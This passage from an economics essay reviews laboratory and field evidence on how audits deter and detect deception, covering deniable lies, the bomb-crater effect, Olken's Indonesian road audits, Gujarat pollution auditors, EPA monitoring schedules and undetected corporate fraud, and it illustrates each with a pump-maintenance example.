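| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know what senders gain by lying | 14% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 5% |

When the fifth period counted ten times as much, the share of senders who waited to lie was almost exactly what perfect reasoning predicts. But they earned 675 points, compared with 403 for senders who lied earlier, whereas the two groups would have earned the same under perfect reasoning.

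Neither theory explains the last row. Senders who flipped a coin in each period would produce the waiting pattern 3% of the time, so the 5% looks like chance. The fifteen low-stakes periods after the important one made more difference than they should have, and Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge they have no good explanation.

Experience made receivers more careful. Each person played five games in the standard version. In the last two, 30% of the receivers whom a patient liar had already fooled were cautious in the fifth period, compared with 3% of the others. These groups were small, but the pattern was similar when receivers knew the senders' payoffs. In the first two games of that version, senders who waited to lie still earned about 100 points more than those who lied early, but the advantage then disappeared. Knowing the sender's motive therefore didn't protect beginners, though it seems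 to have helped them learn from being deceived.

### Lies that an audit can't expose

Receivers in the Paris game could recognise any lie once they saw the truth. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, gave liars more choice. In their game, a project manager receives three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and tells an investor how many stars there are. The investor decides whether to invest, and the computer then turns over one of the cards at random. The investment succeeds if that card has a star. The manager earns 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 otherwise, whether or not the investment succeeds.

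Turning over one card amounts to auditing a third of what the manager knows. If the manager claims three stars and the card is blank, the investor knows the claim was a lie. But one card can never disprove a claim of two stars, because a manager with two stars also has a blank card. Tergiman and Villeval call such lies deniable.

In Lyon, 162 participants, half of them acting as managers, played 27 periods. In one version, the computer matched each manager with an investor at random in every period. In the other, the same pairs stayed together throughout, so managers had a reputation to protect. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each kind of lie when their cards gave them the opportunity.

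| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | Changing investors | Same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | 100% | 28% | 1% |
| Claims three stars, has one | 67% | 31% | 3% |
| Claims three stars, has two | 33% | 42% | 17% |
| Deniable lie | 0% | 52% | 47% |

Managers who kept the same investor, and so had a reputation to protect, almost stopped telling the riskiest lies, but they told deniable lies about as often as managers whose investors changed. Among managers who lied, 47% of those with the same investor told only deniable lies and reported three stars truthfully, compared with 9% of those whose investors changed. Among liars with the same investor, those who used this strategy earned an average of 203 tokens a period, compared with 172 for the rest.

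Tergiman and Villeval's figures show that managers were also more honest when they kept the same investor, so the conclusion that people "simply hide their lies better" is too pessimistic. Managers with one star told the truth 28% of the time when investors changed and 50% of the time when they kept the same one. Their false claims of three stars fell by 23 percentage points, and in nearly all of these cases they told the truth instead of claiming two stars.

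Even so, an investor who counted exposed lies would have overestimated how much more honest managers had become. From the shares of each claim, we can estimate that the card exposed a lie in about 14% of periods when investors changed and about 3% when they stayed the same, a fall of about 80%. False announcements fell by only about 40%, from 50% of the total to 31%.

### Investors who wait for proof

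Investors who stayed with one manager punished exposed lies heavily. They invested only 16% of the time in the period after an exposed lie, compared with 63% after a blank card that didn't expose one. This punishment also cost the investors money, since investing without information about the cards returns 165 tokens on average and keeping the money returns 100.

Investors made much less use of statistical evidence. An honest manager has two or three stars in half of all periods, so he has only a 3% chance of claiming at least two stars five times in a row. But Tergiman and Villeval found no clear sign that investors trusted a manager less because his claims were implausibly good, or because blank cards often followed his claims of two stars. Investors did gradually become less willing to believe a claim of two stars.

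Over 27 periods, most of these investors seem to have reacted only to proof. This is a problem for the argument that false reputations eventually fade, because Cripps and colleagues assume that the principal draws the right conclusion from a long series of ambiguous signals.

In an earlier version of the paper, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) also let some investors choose between two managers. Without lasting relationships, competition made risky lies more common. When the same investor and managers stayed together, an investor who caught one manager lying could switch to the other instead of giving up on investing. Investors earned more as a result, though still far less than if they could have seen the cards.

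The pump funder could make deniable lies easier to expose by asking for more specific reports. Suppose the contractor looks after three pumps, repairs none of them and claims to have repaired two. If the engineer opens one pump, she can't prove that he is lying, because he can say it was the one he didn't repair. If he has to name the two pumps, she can open either of them and prove that the claim is false. She could also disprove the vague claim by opening two pumps, but that takes more work than opening one, and asking him to name the pumps takes almost none.

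### Fines and bonuses

In the funder's inspection game, a heavier fine reduced cheating if the funder kept the money, but a bonus can increase cheating. If the funder can't commit to a visit rate and has to pay the contractor $500 after every clean visit, a visit that finds no cheating costs the funder $800 instead of $300. The funder therefore needs a stronger suspicion before it will send the engineer, and in equilibrium the contractor cheats in about 29% of months instead of 12.5%. If the funder could commit to a visit rate, each dollar of bonus would deter cheating as much as a dollar of fine.

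Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, tested how fines and bonuses affect shirking. In each round, a worker chose high or low effort while an employer decided whether to pay for an inspection. Standard theory predicts that fines for shirkers reduce shirking in this game, while bonuses for workers found working increase shirking.

Fines reduced shirking, but bonuses didn't make people work harder, according to *Inducing Good Behaviour*, a university briefing on research by Nosenzo and colleagues. Employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. Workers earned less than they did without fines, so the gain went to employers.

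These results support the direction of the theory's prediction about fines. They don't test its stranger prediction, that a fine collected by somebody else has no effect on cheating, because the theory predicts that fines reduce cheating in this game.

Inspections also use up money that the two sides could have shared. In the version of the inspection game in *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), combined earnings are highest when the employee works and the employer doesn't inspect. An employer who always inspected might get more effort from the employee but still leave the two worse off overall.

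### The month after an audit

In a repeated tax game, participants receive an income each round, decide how much of it to declare, and pay a fine if a random audit finds that they hid some. The economist Luigi Mittone found that people often declared less in the round after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. Barbara Kastlunger, Mittone and two co-authors studied the effect further in 2009.

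There are two main explanations for why people declare less after an audit. One is that they misjudge chance and think an audit is less likely when they have just had one. The other is loss repair, in which people who have paid a fine evade more to try to win the money back. If people who passed their audit also declare less in the next round, loss repair can't be the reason, because they have no fine to recover.

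If the pump funder decides at random each month whether to send the engineer, with a 12.5% chance of a visit, the month after a visit is no safer for the contractor than any other. A contractor who thinks it is safer will cheat when the risk isn't worth taking. The funder could correct this belief by publishing the results of the monthly draws or pointing out visits that came in successive months. If contractors cheat after a visit because of loss repair, meaning they are trying to recover what they paid in fines, the funder should instead watch those who have recently been fined.

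In Lukyanov's model, by contrast, behaviour is most honest just after an audit, but only because the contractor is unsure how often audits happen. In a tax game with fixed and known audit odds, an audit gives the taxpayer no new information about the auditor, so any effect it has is psychological.

A real contractor may also be right to relax after an inspection. Under the schedule proposed by Varas and colleagues, for instance, each inspection is followed by nearly two months without another. Cheating might then be sensible, and only an experimenter who controls the odds of inspection can show that cheating after one is a mistake.

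### When monitoring reduces effort

In all the threshold calculations, an audit affects the contractor only through the risk of a penalty. But people may also work well out of goodwill, and close monitoring may weaken that goodwill by signalling distrust, an effect economists call crowding out.

In 2008, Dickinson and Villeval published an experiment in which principals could monitor agents and penalise low effort. Most agents worked harder under monitoring, as the standard theory predicts. Above a certain intensity, however, there was evidence that monitoring reduced effort, an effect known as crowding out. The relationship between principal and agent affected whether this happened. Besides costing less, occasional audits may therefore avoid crowding out, though the level at which monitoring became counterproductive in one experiment is a poor guide to how often to audit in other settings.

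The experiment measured effort, not deception. Monitoring could reduce false bills and still lead a resentful contractor to do the minimum on everything the engineer doesn't check. A funder that looked only at audit results would not see this loss of effort.

### Small stakes and known rules

Participants earned about €15 on average in the Paris experiment and €18 in the Lyon experiment, and none risked prosecution or the loss of a career. People who deceive outside the laboratory often have more to gain and more to lose, so it isn't clear whether higher stakes would produce more lying or less.

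The experiments are also weak evidence of how dishonest people are in general. Ettinger and Jehiel's standard version required human senders to lie. In sessions without this requirement, senders still lied 46% of the time, but the game rewarded them for misleading the receiver. Tergiman and Villeval chose rewards high enough to outweigh most people's reluctance to lie. They also made investing profitable on average whatever the manager said, which limited the harm a lie could do.

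Mistakes in reasoning are easier to identify when participants know the rules. Receivers in the Paris experiment knew that one sender in five was a machine, so a wrong guess about that share can't explain why they trusted patient liars. A funder, by contrast, has to estimate how many contractors are honest, and could get it wrong.

Participants in both deception experiments also received some evidence in every period. The Paris receivers learned whether each message was true, and the Lyon investors always saw one card. A funder that visits one month in ten would get much less evidence to correct a naive view of its contractor, and a patient contractor would have fewer audits to pass.

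However, the participants had little practice, and those in Paris became more cautious after a patient liar fooled them. Ettinger and Jehiel reply that organisations keep replacing experienced people with newcomers, so there are always some who haven't learned this lesson. Their results may therefore apply better to a funder's new grants officer than to an auditor who has spent 20 years investigating fraud.

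## Evidence from real audit programmes

Audit programmes have the real stakes that laboratory experiments lack, but their records show only the deceptions that auditors caught. The most useful field studies therefore use a separate measure of the truth, such as holes dug in a road or satellite readings.

### Workers who ignored the slack

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, ran a field experiment in telephone call centres, where employees could file false reports about their own work. The experiment varied how much false reporting employees could see being caught. A significant fraction of them behaved as economists usually assume workers do, as "rational cheaters" who shirk or lie whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. But a substantial proportion didn't take advantage when less false reporting appeared to be caught.

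This evidence concerns deterrence, and it supports the threshold model for only some of the workforce. It also bears on the calculations about clean records, which produced strong conclusions only by assuming that many agents never deceive. The call-centre results suggest that such people exist but don't show how many there are, because an employee's behaviour could also stay the same when monitoring changes if they lie equally often regardless of monitoring, or if they still think the risk is too high.

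The pump funder could use a similar design to learn more from its audits, by making the engineer's visits rare and secretly paying a mechanic in the next town to open the pumps. A deceptive contractor who thinks nobody is looking might cheat in 80% of months. If the mechanic spots 80% of false bills, one check that finds nothing wrong lowers the probability that the contractor is deceptive from 20% to 8%. However, some pumps would be neglected, because the funder has stopped deterring the contractor in order to learn about him.

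### An audit for every village

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, raised the audit rate for village road projects in Indonesia from about 4% to 100%. Each of the 608 villages was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a government grant that was typically about $8,800. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers. Before construction began, villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that the government's audit agency would definitely audit them, and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

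Olken's engineers measured theft separately. They dug ten holes, 40 centimetres square, at random points in every road and estimated how much material the village had used. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand always blows away, so Olken built four short test roads where he knew nothing had been stolen and measured how much material normally disappears. Missing spending was the difference between what a village claimed to have spent and what the engineers estimated the road had cost.

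| Part of the project | Missing with a 4% chance of an audit | Missing with a certain audit | Estimated effect in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 (4.4) |
| Road and extras such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | −9.1 (4.3) |
| Road materials only | 24.0% | 16.2% | −7.8 (5.3) |
| Unskilled road labour only | 31.2% | 23.1% | −7.7 (10.8) |

Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 per village. For the road alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 17-point fall to no effect, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. When Olken compared villages only within his randomisation groups, the estimate for the road alone shrank to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. He explains that 13 of the 50 groups dropped out of that comparison because they had usable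 data from only audited or only unaudited villages. The estimate for the road and its extras stayed at nine points.

The experiment measures deterrence almost in isolation, because the engineers surveyed the roads before the final audits took place. Auditors had visited one village in each audited subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real. Olken found that the effect did not differ significantly between those villages and the ones still waiting for their audit. The fall in missing spending therefore seems to come from fear of an audit, not from corrections that auditors ordered. A principal that struggles to make its promises believable might copy these early visits.

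The study is less useful to a principal deciding how often to audit, because it compares audit rates of 4% and 100% and tests nothing in between. The 96-point rise in the audit rate saved eight points of spending, an average of one point for every 12, but the savings may not be spread evenly across that range. In the threshold model, a rise from 4% to 20% might stop nearly all theft or none of it, depending on what officials can gain and lose.

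Theft at the old rate is unsurprising under that model. If auditors had an 80% chance of exposing a theft when they audited, as the pump engineer does, a 4% audit rate would deter an official only if the fine were at least about 30 times the amount he could steal.

### Why a certain audit didn't stop the theft

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. Olken warns that this level is less certain than the difference between villages, because it depends on his estimate of normal losses. The threshold formula can account for the continued theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. More often, an official who was caught had to return the money in public. If the shame hurt him as much as losing the same amount again, even a certain audit would deter him only if it had at least a 50% chance of exposing the theft.

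The auditors probably had a much smaller chance than that of proving anything. They reported some problem in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages hadn't kept their daily ledger properly, 38% had broken the rules for buying materials, and 17% lacked receipts. A missing receipt may result from theft or carelessness, so it isn't enough to convict anybody.

An audit finding is also weak evidence of dishonesty when nearly every village receives one. If auditors found problems in 95% of dishonest villages and 85% of honest ones, then by Bayes' rule a finding would raise the odds of dishonesty by only 12%.

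A principal who looks only at whether an audit found something would lose most of what these auditors knew. The auditors filled in a checklist on each project, and a village that scored one standard deviation better on administration had 5.5 points less missing spending (standard error 2.7). Their scores for the physical condition of the road showed no clear relation to the missing money, perhaps because an inspector can't tell how deep the gravel is without digging.

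This result also addresses Olken's initial worry that the auditors might themselves be corrupt. If village officials could have bought any report they wanted, more audits would only have moved money from them to the auditors. The scores matched those of Olken's own engineers too well for the auditors to have been completely corrupt.

Penalties seem to have mattered as well. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that missing spending fell to about 6% in those villages. Exposure could do more harm to a village head facing an election, so this supports the prediction that heavier penalties make audits deter more. But Olken didn't assign elections at random, and village heads near an election may differ from the others in other ways.

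### Cheating where nobody checks

Village officials stole in the way that was hardest to detect. Anyone can find out the price of a truckload of rocks, and the prices in the villages' accounts were accurate even without the extra audits. Exaggerated quantities accounted for all the missing money.

The audits also seem to have pushed officials to profit in other ways. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site, but not whether workers were related to the officials. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely. Only about 30% of households got such work.

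Officials may have hired relatives because they wanted workers they could trust while auditors were watching. Olken considers this explanation but finds some evidence against it, which he describes as suggestive rather than definitive. If personal ties made workers more reliable, officials facing an audit should also have hired more people with many social connections, and they didn't clearly do so. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

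A principal who looked only at what the audit covers would overestimate the improvement, as with the Lyon managers' deniable lies. The Indonesian case is less serious, because a nephew who is given a job may still build the road, while missing gravel is no use to the village.

### When the auditor deceives too

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential for pollution must hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on what happens when auditors no longer depend on the plants they audit.

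Before the experiment, nobody involved believed the audit reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors couldn't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Under this system, each plant had a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen. The median back-check took place ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks also received more money.

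The researchers later back-checked some plants under the old system too, without telling the auditors in advance. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low figure. On average, auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.3 standard deviations. The new system closed 50% to 70% of that gap, depending on the estimation method, and cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

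The experiment therefore measures the deterrence of auditors directly, and also shows how much more a regulator could learn from their reports. Suppose 40 of every 100 readings should exceed the limit, and auditors never invent violations. Under the old system, auditors would pass all 60 compliant readings and 29 of the 40 violations, so a passing report would lower the probability of a violation only from 40% to 33%. If auditors passed six violations instead of 29, a passing report would lower the probability to 9%.

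Plants under the new system also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of other plants in a survey about six months after the last audit. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Auditors' greater honesty raised the sensitivity of audits, and the plants responded as the threshold model predicts.

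### One auditor, two standards

Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and still found that auditors were more truthful under the new one. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

This fits poorly with models that divide agents into honest and deceptive types. A regulator that looked only at a firm's back-checked reports might conclude that the firm was honest and wrongly trust its other reports. The auditors behaved more like the agency in Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's model, which carries out the projects it knows the funder may inspect and steals from the others.

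If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies readings on ten visits in a year has an 89% chance that the engineers will repeat at least one of them. A single discrepancy doesn't prove falsification, because pollution can change in ten days, so the researchers averaged each auditor's discrepancies across many readings. Such averages let a principal act on the kind of statistical evidence that the Lyon investors mostly ignored.

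It isn't clear how much of the improvement the back-checks caused, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together with random assignment and higher pay. They argue that each measure needs the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor could gain from a reputation for leniency even if an engineer sometimes repeated his readings. Random assignment wouldn't make auditors carry out a laboratory test if their pay didn't cover its cost.

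Auditors seem to have cared about more than the bonus. In the second year, the most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, a difference of 17,500. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, so an auditor who thought only about that year's bonus would still have made up the readings. Auditors may have feared losing their licence or their place in the scheme. Accuracy already had some value to them in the first year, when the scheme set no explicit penalty for inaccuracy. Duflo and colleagues also find some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped further.

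This gives the pump funder a reason to test the engineer as well as the contractor. If the engineer visits the same ten pumps every year and the contractor pays her travel costs, her clean reports may be very weak evidence. Sending a second engineer, unannounced, to reopen one pump in five would be a more reliable check than having the first engineer visit twice as often.

### Clean air every sixth day

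The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires every county to keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites take a reading only once every six days. It publishes the dates in advance each year, so anyone can look up when these audits will happen. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to examine pollution on the five days between readings.

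The study covers 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The satellite passes over each site at about 10:30 every morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle. Over time, the monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap.

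Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. The gap didn't appear around sites that took a reading every day, or around those that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site in the EPA's network shut down, the gap closed, mainly because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days. This suggests that somebody had been reducing pollution on those days rather than moving it to other days.

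The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it varied widely over time. It exceeded 7% when a county's recorded pollution in the previous month was above the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. The monitors were therefore least reliable when the EPA most needed them. If pollution on the ground changed in proportion to the satellite measure, a county with a 7% gap and a recorded average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, would have a true average of almost 16.

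In this study, deterrence lasted for one day. The result supports the prediction that agents respond to an announced audit with window dressing, and it shows how quickly they can revert when relapsing carries no penalty.

### Who games the monitors

Factories near a monitor have little reason to cut pollution just to lower its readings, since each contributes only part of what it measures. They also don't usually see the previous month's readings in time to act on them. Local governments do, and they bear many of the consequences if a county fails the air-quality standard, including tighter rules for its factories and sometimes the loss of federal road funding.

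Zou therefore looked at public warnings that ask people to drive less or use less energy when the air is likely to be bad. Local agencies have some discretion over when to issue them. Among 6,232 warnings, a new one was about 10% more likely to start on a monitored day. He estimates that the monitoring schedule affected about 100 warnings. This is evidence of some coordination by local governments, but it can't explain the whole gap. Large gaps were especially likely in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so can cut back for a day.

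Random monitoring dates would eliminate the predictable schedule, but they might not stop the gaming if local agencies operate the monitors and so learn each date before the reading. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because random dates would be harder to administer.

More frequent readings may be an easier remedy. The gap was less than 0.3% and statistically insignificant around sites that took a reading every third day. This comparison isn't randomised, since the EPA often monitors dirtier areas more frequently, and Zou also found signs of gaming at some of these sites when no daily monitor was nearby. But the comparison suggests that an agent who can easily behave well one day in six may find it too burdensome to do so one day in three.

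Taking six times as many readings would only about double the cost of a site. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site costs about $21,000 a year with readings every sixth day and $41,000 with daily ones, or around $66 for each extra day. If costs rise evenly with the number of readings, monitoring every third day would cost about $25,000 a year. The pump engineer has no similar saving, because she has to make the long drive every time.

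### The years after a tax audit

Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw studied a British programme that selects income tax returns for audit at random. They found that people reported more tax for at least five years after an audit, although the effect faded. In laboratory tax games, by contrast, volunteers often declare less income just after an audit.

The increase came from people whose audits had found errors, and it lasted longer for types of income that stay fairly steady from year to year. Advani and his colleagues think this is because the audit gives the tax authority a reliable figure to compare with later returns. Someone caught hiding $10,000 of pension income can't easily leave it out the following year, but someone with irregular freelance work can more plausibly claim a bad year.

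If they are right, the audit deters the agent because he knows the principal has learned something from it. In Lukyanov's explanation, the agent instead behaves well after an audit because he learns that the auditor is more active than he thought. Both effects could occur together, but a tax authority's records don't show what taxpayers believe about the audit rate.

The pump funder could use its audits in the same way. If the engineer records the condition of every piston she sees, a contractor who bills three months later for replacing one she found sound will have to explain why it wore out so quickly. The record keeps some of its value after the visit, especially for parts that wear predictably.

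### The frauds nobody finds

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected at large American public companies. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, so frauds that had begun earlier were more likely to be discovered.

Suppose the pump funder's engineer resigns in disgrace, and her replacement reopens every pump she had approved. He exposes fraud by nine contractors in a hundred. In the other regions, ordinary visits expose three in a hundred. If contractors in all the regions were equally dishonest, ordinary visits catch at most a third of frauds, and fewer if the replacement missed some too.

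Dyck and his colleagues used this reasoning and found that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The method depends on Andersen's clients having been no more fraudulent than other companies. If they were more fraudulent, the true detection rate is higher than a third.

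Their study measures detection rather than deterrence, and its estimate can be used directly in Bayes' rule. An investor who starts with a 10% suspicion that a company is committing fraud, and learns only that nobody has exposed one there, should lower that suspicion to about 7%. The clean record is only mildly reassuring, even though the company has a yearly outside audit and both regulators and journalists have reason to expose fraud. People also work to conceal corporate fraud, so the figure may not apply to simpler deceptions, such as leaving an old piston in a pump.

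### What the principals believed

Most field studies measure how agents respond when audits change, but few measure how the principal's beliefs change, although informing those beliefs is half the purpose of an audit. In Gujarat, for example, Duflo and colleagues noted that the regulator's review of audit reports had been mostly a formality, which was reasonable given how little information the reports carried. Their main results concern the auditors' accuracy and the plants' emissions, not whether officials came to trust the new reports.

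Olken's study contains some discouraging evidence on villagers' beliefs about corruption. Villagers stood to lose from a bad road, and the building team couldn't collect its next instalment until a village meeting had approved its accounts. When Olken's surveyors asked villagers about corruption in the project, their suspicions were higher where the team had exaggerated the price of materials. But their suspicions bore almost no relation to missing quantities of materials, which accounted for all of the loss on average. Villagers seem to have based their beliefs on prices, which were the one thing they could check but which officials rarely inflated.

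Olken also tried to make the meetings a better check. In some villages, chosen at random, his team handed out hundreds of invitations, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form. Overall missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials. Workers had a personal reason to find out whether somebody had pocketed their pay, whereas the loss from missing materials was shared by the whole village.

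Adding comment forms to the invitations did not make villagers more likely to discuss corruption, but it raised the share of meetings that took serious action, such as demanding the return of money or asking for an outside audit, by 1.5 percentage points, from a little over 2%. Olken suggests that villagers learned little about the project from the forms, but did learn that their neighbours had the same complaints. When the principal is a group, evidence of deception may therefore not be enough to make it act, because each member also has to believe that the others will support him.
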